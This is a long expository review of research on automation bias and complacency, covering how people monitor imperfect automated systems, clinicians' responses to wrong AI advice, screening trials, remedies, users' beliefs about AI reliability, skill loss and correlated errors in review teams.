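In the flight simulation, a fault that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds, and never overlooked a fault when she did, would have caught only half of the faults that the software missed. Whether 20 seconds was too long depends on what she was doing between glances. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated, but they had also said that the software was imperfect and that participants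 had to supervise it.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes up Moray's question by calculating the best way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from an earlier experiment, they found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people get used to a system.

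The best reply to Moray is that the groups monitored differently. If the best strategy doesn't depend on reliability, people whose software had constant reliability should have watched the gauges as closely as people whose software had changing reliability, so at least one group was using the wrong strategy. The people with changing reliability probably weren't watching too much. They caught more faults, and their tracking apparently suffered little, since Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the groups tracked the target.

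A defender of Moray could answer that a system whose reliability keeps changing deserves more attention, just as the officer's occasional checks are worth more than the rule suggests. That would justify extra vigilance in the group using such a system, but it doesn't explain why the group with the steadier system could not have caught more faults with no apparent downside. Moray is right that a missed fault alone doesn't prove complacency. A researcher also has to say how much checking the task deserved, and few researchers outside the laboratory try to.

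### Clinicians and wrong advice

Researchers can study automation bias more directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Many recent experiments of this kind involve clinicians, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several of them. In experiments with medical images, clinicians' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez nevertheless considers the evidence of harm weaker than the evidence of benefit, because it comes from single studies, simulated reading sessions and other less conclusive designs.

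The effect can be much smaller. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers. Each participant judged three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. They first said whether they saw anything wrong, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. The researchers had deliberately used a model that did well in the laboratory but poorly on images from a real hospital.

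Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points, from 62.3% to 57.5%, when it was wrong. The fall was 9.6 points for students and 4.3 for qualified radiographers. The overall fall was not among the statistically significant results, and participants were working in poor conditions, 43% of them on a mobile phone. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 33% of the time, compared with 19% for qualified staff.

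Inexperienced clinicians also did worse in another small study. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each. For two of the children, software underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested whether the child met the criteria. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right.

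The percentages imply that this result rests on only ten decisions made with wrong advice, about four of them by trainees. The trained clinicians also did better with wrong advice than with right advice (67% and 56%), probably by chance, given the small numbers. The clinicians' confidence is perhaps more informative. It was high whether or not the software was right, so those who had made mistakes had little reason to look again.

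Neither study shows how many of the errors would have happened anyway. A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the software may have followed it, or may have been misled by the same symptoms. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment that separates these two explanations. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed the doctor its suggestions in only 140, chosen at random.

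The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations in which doctors could see it, and in 29 of these (57%) the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it. In the other consultations, the suggestion was hidden. It was wrong in 47 of them, and in 19 of those (40%) the doctor gave the same wrong diagnosis without seeing it. Most of the agreement apparently came from hard cases that doctors and the assistant got wrong independently, rather than from overreliance.

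After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated that seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8. The experiment was too small to show whether the assistant caused overreliance, but a substantial effect remains quite possible.

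The assistant did help the doctors overall. They included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it, after the same adjustment. The benefit was greatest in the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter the doctors did 7.7 points worse with the assistant. This pattern is plausible because doctors have the most to lose by listening to a machine when a case is easy. However, the researchers classified cases by how well the unaided doctors had done on them. A case that those doctors got right by luck would count as easy and then seem to get worse with the assistant, so chance could explain part of the pattern. Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, is among the affiliations listed on the paper.

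### Doctors who change their minds, and doctors who do not

If all the advice in an experiment is good, the results can't show whether people judged the advice or simply obeyed it. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American doctors a video of an actor describing chest pain. The doctors answered four questions, got help from GPT-4, a language model, and could then change their answers. The average score rose from 47% to 65% among the half who saw a white man in the role, and from 63% to 80% among the half who saw a Black woman.

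The doctors were clearly willing to change their minds, and in this trial it helped them. But the trial included no deliberately wrong advice. Only 12% of the doctors had at first made the right choice, which was to send the patient to the emergency department. Most had chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the same question to a later version of ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too, which most of the doctors would have seen as confirmation of their first choice.

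In another trial, doctors seem to have relied on a language model too little. Sánchez describes it as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had it would have done far better by copying its answers. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this looks more like disuse than misuse.

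How advice reaches people may explain some of the difference. Goh and colleagues showed doctors two of GPT-4's answers after the doctors had given their own, and let them question it about the other two. A doctor who only has access to a chatbot must decide to ask it, ask it well, and recognise a good answer. But the trials also used different cases and questions, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

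All these experiments measure automation bias better than complacency. In the simulated consultations the assistant's main suggestion was wrong 38% of the time, and in the radiography study the AI was wrong about 43% of the examinations. The radiographers judged three examinations each, too few to get used to a system that is nearly always right. A person who has seen 500 correct answers in a row may be much less careful with the next one than any of these participants were.

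### Screening in routine care

The best evidence from routine care, the MASAI trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, is more reassuring. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer from each mammogram. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

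According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, with 44% less reading. These results alone would not rule out complacency, because the radiologists could have found more of the cancers that the software flagged while missing others that it rated as low risk. Many such missed cancers would have been found when the women developed symptoms before their next screening.

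The researchers therefore counted these cancers, which doctors call interval cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

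Software has also helped doctors during colonoscopies, in which they look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the video, and in 40.4% when it didn't. In a trial with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1% with the software. Checking the software is unusually easy here because the doctor is already looking at the bowel, and a false alarm requires little more than a second look at one spot.

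These trials compare one way of working with another, so they don't show what individual doctors did when the software was wrong. Some of the Swedish radiologists may well have missed a cancer because of a low risk score. If so, the extra cancers that the software helped them find outnumbered those they missed this way. None of the trials measured whether fewer patients died of cancer.

MASAI also succeeded partly because of how the programme used the software. In line with the checking rule, the programme dropped the second reading where a cancer was unlikely and kept it where one was more likely. It did not ask radiologists to stay equally alert for every image while the software did most of the reading.

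### Remedies for the individual user

A remedy can change any part of the checking rule. It can make checks easier, make them more likely to catch errors, direct them to the outputs most likely to be wrong, or make the checker bear more of the loss from errors. Most proposals for individual users try one of the first three.

One approach, cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept advice, most simply by having them record their own answer first. Sánchez similarly recommends forming a view before consulting the system, treating its output as one piece of evidence, and looking into any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a framework and does not claim that it improves patients' outcomes.

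Both the radiographers and the doctors who watched the chest pain video answered before they saw the AI's advice. Answering first did not stop the students from losing 9.6 points when the advice was wrong. They might have lost more if they had seen the advice first, but neither experiment included a group that saw it first. Answering first also requires people to do the whole job before getting any help, and it can't help someone like the council officer, who asked the software because she didn't know the answer.

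Another approach is to show how uncertain the system is. Suppose the council's software gets 1% of its answers wrong, and can mark the most doubtful 10%, which contain half the errors. In 1,000 answers, 100 are marked, and five of those are wrong. Checking only the marked answers costs £200 and prevents losses of £700, a net saving of £500. Checking everything would cost £2,000 and prevent losses of £1,400. However, if the officer checks only the marked answers, she misses the five errors among the others, as well as one or two marked errors that she overlooks.

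Using a model's confidence to decide which answers to check works only if the errors are concentrated among the answers it is unsure about. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that showing a model's uncertainty can help people trust it appropriately. But in the radiography study, the AI missed an abnormality in one examination while reporting 99.3% confidence. A radiographer who used the percentage to decide where to look would have skipped that examination.

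Explanations are another popular remedy, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. The heatmaps in the radiography study served as explanations by showing which parts of the image the AI had used. On examinations with something to find, participants' accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% once they also saw the AI's diagnosis. The autism software underlined the sentences behind each suggestion, but the trainees still went along with the wrong suggestions.

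An explanation is more likely to help if it makes the answer easier to check. A heatmap shows a radiographer which parts of the image most affected the AI's answer, but she still has to decide whether the bone is broken. If the council's software linked to the exact line in the parking rules, the officer could check the answer against it in a few seconds. If that cut the cost of a check from £2 to 20p, checking would be worthwhile at error rates as low as about 0.14%. This works only if the officer opens the link and the linked rules are current.

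Organisations can also plant errors to keep people alert. If only one in 1,000 answers is wrong, a manager can secretly add 20 wrong ones so that a checker has a reasonable chance of finding something. The manager can then see how many the checker catches. A checker who finds 14 of the 20 is catching roughly 70%. Organisations seldom know this rate, but they need it to apply the checking rule. The manager must remove every planted error before anybody acts on it.

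In the flight simulator experiment, people whose software failed seven times in every block were no better at catching failures than people whose software failed twice. People kept watching when the software's reliability changed. A steady supply of planted errors might therefore soon become part of the routine, and a manager might do better to plant many errors in some weeks and none in others. This is a guess based on an experiment with gauges, and it would need to be tested in an office or a hospital.

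Warnings and training are the cheapest remedies, and lawmakers have turned to them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias, and to disregard or override that output. Like the reporting duties for high-risk systems, these requirements will not apply to most suppliers until December 2027 or later.

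Being aware of automation bias may not do much to prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded this in 2010, and Sánchez reports a more recent trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors trained in AI. Sánchez also notes that training doctors to avoid mental shortcuts has had inconsistent results, partly because gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases do. A doctor who knows about automation bias but has never seen a particular rare disease will still struggle to reject a wrong diagnosis of it.

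The Act gives overseers the power to reject an output, but they also need time to check it. In the simulated consultations in Madrid, doctors with the AI assistant took 11% longer than doctors without it, or about 35 seconds more per patient. A clinic that buys such an assistant to see more patients will be tempted to cut that extra time.

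## What users come to believe about the system and about themselves

Few people check everything, so most users guess where the system goes wrong and check there. That guess is part of a user's mental model, a working idea of what the system does and when it fails. Users build this model mainly from the errors they notice, and they mistake the errors they miss for successes.

Suppose the council officer asks her software 100 questions about office opening hours and 100 about appeals. It gets four of the opening-hours questions wrong and ten of the appeals questions. She knows the opening hours and spots all four errors, but she doesn't know the appeal rules and spots only one of the ten. The software therefore seems to her 96% accurate on opening hours and 99% accurate on appeals, so she will check its answers about opening hours more carefully.

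A warning at the start may help only for a while. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, a theoretical preprint, models a user's view of a system as a weighted average of what people have told her and what she has seen:

perceived reliability = (weight × stated reliability + outputs seen to be right) ÷ (weight + outputs seen)

Suppose an officer hears that her software is right 90% of the time and gives that statement as much weight as 20 answers she has seen herself. If she then sees 80 answers with no visible error and counts them all as right, her estimate rises to (18 + 80) ÷ 100, or 98%. If the stated rate is accurate, about eight of those 80 answers were wrong. Trattner's model assumes that people find out whether each answer was right, but the officer usually doesn't.

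### Learning the pattern of errors

Even people who get full feedback take a while to learn where a system fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had online workers play a game inspecting objects on an assembly line with help from an AI system called Marvin, which labelled each object as defective or not. The player could accept the label or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing the answer earned nothing. The game generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could do well only by learning Marvin's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

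For one worker, Marvin mislabelled every small circle. The worker accepted a wrong label for a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. The worker then accepted several wrong labels for small blue circles before learning to override those too. After accepting another wrong label for a small red circle, the worker finally realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

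This worker's early rule was too narrow, so the worker missed errors. A rule can also be too broad. Someone who distrusted all small shapes would have caught every error but also rejected many of Marvin's correct labels.

Players earned less when the errors followed two separate patterns instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features to consider. Randomness in the errors also affected how well players learned. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and never about others, and players gradually learned what to do. When Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near half. Language models, which can write a good essay but miscount the letters in a word, probably most resemble this last version.

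The game may make learning look easier than it is. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which may also have removed some slow learners. Players also saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas the officer might not hear about a wrong deadline for months, if at all.

### Updates that move the errors

A user who has learned where a system fails can be worse off after an update. Suppose the officer's software answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them about appeals, and gets 50 wrong, all about appeals. She has noticed the pattern, so she checks every answer about appeals and nothing else. As before, a check catches 70% of errors. The supplier then releases a new version that makes only 20 errors.

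| Version | Errors about appeals (checked) | Errors elsewhere (unchecked) | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| New, with errors in the same place | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| New, with errors about council tax | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, the software makes 60% fewer errors than the old version, yet more errors reach residents. The officer also still makes 100 checks that cannot find anything.

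In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with the same game. Players completed 150 rounds, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Players did better than they would have without the update if the new version made no new errors, but worse if it did, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

The payoffs in the game made this result more likely. A player who knew the boundary perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object from the old Marvin and 3.4 cents from the new one. With a gain of 0.2 cents per object, a player would need 80 objects to make up for accepting one wrong label, and only 75 rounds remained. The researchers chose a heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions. Where errors do little harm or people use the new version for years, a more accurate system could be worth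 the disruption.

Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They calculated it for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. Each new model was more accurate than the old one, as measured by AUROC, but the average compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. However, the old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, which is probably a bigger change than most updates make.

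An update can also be harmful despite a high score. In the council example, the old software got 950 answers right, and the version that fails on council tax gets 930 of those right, a score of 98%. The 20 new errors do so much damage because they are all in answers about council tax, which the officer has stopped checking.

Developers can train a model to avoid new errors. Ordinary training penalises every error in the same way, whether or not the old version made it. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right:

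total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ, the weight of the second penalty. In tests, a moderate weight made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to 100% could reduce accuracy considerably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, though the benefit varied widely between users. A supplier with thousands of customers may not know what each has learned to trust, but it could at least tell customers that the model has changed.

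### What visible errors teach

Noticing an error can also change how much people use a system in general. Earlier research found that people gave up on simple algorithms after minor mistakes they would have forgiven in a human adviser. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether the kind of error matters as well as the number. They expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard tasks, because errors on easy tasks are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable.

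In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each successful diagram earned 50 cents. A computer drew a random price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what using the tool is worth to them.

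Participants bid an average of 27 cents after the tool made one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. They bid 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Two earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate after it fails at something easy. In this experiment too, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did. Participants saw a summary of the tool's results before they bid, which may have drawn their attention to the number of errors rather than their type.

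Bids fell by only six cents as the number of errors rose from one to five. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the chance to use the tool is worth 45 cents if they expect it to succeed 90% of the time and 25 cents if they expect it to succeed 50% of the time, so bids should have fallen by 20 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected different results from those in the demonstration. They may also have learned too little from what they saw.

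Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found more direct evidence of this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 people an AI assistant for three tasks of ten questions each. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. After every question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

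The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. Under the rule, a wrong answer should lower her estimate to seven out of 11, or 64%. The researchers estimated how firmly each participant held a belief by asking in advance how one right or wrong answer would change it. When participants then saw actual answers, they revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the rule. The person in this example would have lowered her estimate to 67%.

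Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's started the next task about 3 points higher, or 4 by a simpler analysis. The council officer might likewise trust a deadline from the software more because it had just written her a good letter.

Biswas and colleagues regard any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same, and a system that is poor at one kind of question may well be poor at another. Some of the carry-over may also come from people who give high estimates for everything, although the main analysis partly allowed for this. The assistant was also always worst at grammar and best at pictures, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of its accuracy from that of the task.

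### Confidence that comes from the machine

In the same experiment, people handed more questions to the assistant when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in their own ability. The way a system presents its answers can influence both beliefs.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in those answers after reading the model's text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally see only the text. In the paper's illustration, a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the explanation is 95% sure the answer is right. The researchers call this difference the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's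 probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones than readers' judgments do.

The 301 participants read answers from three models that are now old. In the first experiment, they saw the models' usual explanations and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. In the second, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed.

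Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who expected the accuracy she saw in everyday use would have guessed too high even if the wording hadn't misled her. But the choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length.

A machine's confidence can also change how people see their own ability. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict individuals' incomes and state their confidence in each prediction. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI that displayed its confidence, and 40 alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and the change persisted when they worked alone again.

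The danger is that users' confidence changes while their ability stays the same. Suppose someone is right 65% of the time and knows it. If working with an AI that reports 85% confidence raises her own confidence to 75%, she is now overconfident by 10 points and sees less reason to ask for a second opinion. Someone who had been underconfident could end up better calibrated. Practice over 120 predictions might also change people's confidence, but this would not obviously move it towards the AI's. Participants' confidence aligned less with the AI's when they learned after each prediction whether it was right, which suggests that people adopt the AI's confidence partly because they have little other information about their own accuracy.

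People may also take credit for the machine's work. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which participants solved logic problems like those in an American law school admission test. In the first, with 246 participants, help from a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People often overestimate themselves without help, so the model may not have caused all of that gap.

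Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, but this pattern shrank or disappeared when people used the model. Koch suggests that people judge their ability by the quality of what they produce, and that almost everybody produces something good with a model's help. This explanation of other researchers' results is plausible, but Koch hasn't tested it.

People who overestimate their own competence may rely on an AI too little, rather than accept more of its errors. Koch also cites an experiment with 249 participants by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju that found this tendency. Someone who gains confidence from a machine might later ignore its advice, including advice that would have corrected a mistake.

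### Errors that outlast the system

People can learn a system's errors by using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images in a simulated medical task, some with help from a system that made a systematic error. Those volunteers kept making the same error when they later worked without the system. An organisation that withdraws a faulty tool might still have staff who repeat its mistakes, which a software audit would not detect.

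This could happen even if the volunteers were neither lazy nor biased, because they were new to the task and learned it from the system's answers. People who learn from wrongly labelled examples will learn a wrong rule, much as a classifier does. An experienced pathologist might resist because she already has her own rule, but a trainee who learns the job using the software is in much the same position as the volunteers unless somebody corrects her.

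People and algorithms can also amplify each other's biases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) found that algorithms trained on slightly biased human judgments became more biased than the people had been. People who then worked with such an algorithm became more biased, often without realising how much it had influenced them.

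A simplified example shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose that 55 of 100 people describe an ambiguous face as sad and 45 describe it as happy. A classifier that must give one answer, and is trained to match people's answers as often as possible, will label every such face as sad. If new users' answers then shift a third of the way towards the classifier's, the share of "sad" answers will rise from 55% to 70%.

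This amplification depends on people sharing a bias. If their errors go in different directions, the same process cancels many of them out, and the classifier may be more accurate than a typical person. Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate algorithm improved people's judgments. The faces in the example are ambiguous, and people probably change their judgments less when they can clearly see that the machine is wrong.

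### Loss of skill

Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge warned, so someone who uses a system for long enough may also become worse at catching its errors. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. During practice, students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better than students without one, and students with a tutoring version did 127% better. On a later test without AI, students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, largely avoided this harm.

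These students had failed to learn something, which differs from losing a skill they already had. An experiment on management consultants by Wiles and colleagues (2026), which Trattner summarises, had a milder result. The consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4. When they later answered questions without it, they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources, but Trattner doesn't suggest that they knew less.

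Trattner's theory may explain such results. People remember how to judge a claim mainly because they have practised checking the evidence, and an accurate assistant gives them less reason to practise. For example, if an assistant correctly tells a user that a trial in trained athletes doesn't show whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, she can copy that verdict without thinking about who took part. If she is instead asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict, she has to consider for herself whether the participants resemble the people the claim is about.

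The theory predicts that people who believe an assistant makes mistakes will remember more than people who believe it is always right, unless the task forces everyone to check. Trattner's simulations of the model show only what follows from its assumptions. The theory also applies only when people practise with a correct explanation after every claim, which few workplaces provide.

Evidence about experienced professionals is harder to get. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients afterwards. One explanation is that they had come to depend on the software to point out suspicious spots.

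However, this was an observational study, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. Suppose half of the patients are high-risk, and doctors find adenomas in 40% of them and 20% of the rest, for an overall rate of 30%. If the doctors then use AI mainly for high-risk patients, and only a quarter of those they examine without it are high-risk, the rate for unaided examinations falls to 25% with no change in anyone's skill. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age, but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch about who needs the software.

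Something else may also have changed at about the same time, such as the number of patients each doctor saw in a day. A comparison with clinics that did not introduce AI would help rule out a general trend. Randomly assigning clinics to get AI or not in a trial, and later testing all the doctors without it, would be better.

Even a real fall in detection rates would not show that the doctors had lost a skill. They might still recognise an adenoma perfectly well but search less carefully because they had become used to the software's help. A reminder might fix careless searching but not a loss of skill. A before-and-after comparison cannot show which of these happened.

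A clinic may have reason to keep using AI even if its doctors get worse at finding adenomas without it. Suppose doctors who have never used the software find adenomas in 40% of patients. Once they are used to it, they find them in 50% with the software and 35% without it. The clinic then finds adenomas in more patients than before, as long as the software is available for more than a third of examinations. But the 50% may not last, because it includes adenomas that the software misses and the doctors find. If their own skill keeps fading, they will find fewer of those.

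## How one error passes through a team

When one checker misses mistakes, organisations often add another. For example, a colleague rereads a letter, or a manager signs it off. This works well if the second person is likely to notice what the first one missed. Often they are not, because both have seen the same machine output or each is relying on the other to catch mistakes.

### Shared advice and shared mistakes

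Two independent checks that each catch 70% of errors reduce 200 wrong outputs to 18. If the second check instead catches only 20% of the errors the first one missed, it removes 12 of the remaining 60, and 48 get through.

Her manager might never suspect this. If she also catches 128 of the 140 errors her colleague finds, she catches 140 of the 200 in all, so she would still score 70% if tested alone. Both reviewers are as able as before, but they tend to catch the same errors, such as a misspelt street name, and miss the same ones, such as a plausible deadline.

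Errors that tend to occur on the same cases are correlated. The correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is 0 if one person's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 if both always go wrong on the same cases. For these two reviewers it is about 0.71. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a group of n people is worth:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

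The two reviewers are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, and five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7.

The formula for the effective number comes from the variance of an average, which measures how widely the average scatters. When n people estimate something independently, this variance is one person's variance divided by n. If each pair of estimates has a correlation of ρ, the variance shrinks less, to one person's variance multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance.

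| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/ρ, however many people join, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred judges count as no more than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no checks. It also covers only the scatter in people's judgments, not a bias they share. If the same software shows everyone a wrong deadline of 21 days and they all lean towards it, a larger group will settle more firmly on the wrong answer.

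In *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) measured how shared AI advice affects a majority vote. In virtual reality, volunteers looked down from a simulated drone in poor light and used a cue from an AI system to help judge whether objects on the ground were targets. The researchers later combined the answers of up to eight people and took the majority view. Eight-person teams did better than two-person teams when the cue was right (99% correct against 92%) but slightly worse when it was wrong (43% against 47%).

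Correlation is only part of the explanation. Most of the damage came from the cue's effect on individuals, who were right just 43.5% of the time on average after a wrong cue. Voting makes things worse when most voters are likely to be wrong, so even a vote among eight fully independent people with that accuracy would have been right only about 36% of the time.

Giving more weight to the most confident people's votes helped only a little. With this weighting, eight-person teams were right 54% of the time after a wrong cue. People who felt very sure of an answer were right in only about 58% of such cases.

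In a later experiment, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, varied when the AI's advice arrived. Seventeen people, who knew that the AI made mistakes, had 2.5 seconds to classify each object. When wrong advice came instantly, individuals were right 50% of the time and eight-person teams 74%. When it came after a delay, individuals were right 61% of the time and eight-person teams 100%. The researchers think the delay let people form their own impression, so fewer of them made the same mistake.

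The perfect score should be read with some caution. If eight people voted independently and each was right 61% of the time, a simple majority would be right only about 73% of the time. These teams weighted each vote by how fast the person had responded, which must have raised the score a good deal. The delayed AI was also the more accurate of the two, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because a better record should make people more willing to follow a wrong cue.

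Baker and colleagues base their conclusions about teams on more than 11.7 million simulated decisions, but all of these come from the same 17 people, who never spoke to one another. In a real team, discussion might correct one member's mistake or spread it to others.

### Leaving it to the other checker

Two reviewers can make each other less careful, even if they have different information, because of social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than they would alone. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of errors alone but only 45% when she has a partner. Even if they miss errors independently, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, of them, as many as either would miss alone.

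*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flying task with an automated aid. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to flag, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. In Skitka's report to NASA, students working alone with an aid missed about 41% of unflagged events. Two such students watching independently would both miss only about 17%.

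The crews' results don't show why the second person added so little. Each member may have relaxed because the other was there, or both may have watched the aid instead of the instruments, in which case they would have missed the same events however hard they tried. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The reduction is more encouraging than Parasuraman and Manzey's general conclusion about training. A plausible explanation is that a trained crew can check a wrong instruction against the instruments, but nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no instruction.

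In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked people to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Both groups examined nearly all of each board and rated their effort as high, but those who worked after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed. They seem to have paid less attention, which a supervisor measuring inspection time would not have noticed.

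Cymek and colleagues studied this as social loafing, but it could also be complacency, because the robot was usually right. An experiment could separate the two by adding one group that received boards from an equally accurate human inspector and another that received them from a machine not described as a partner.

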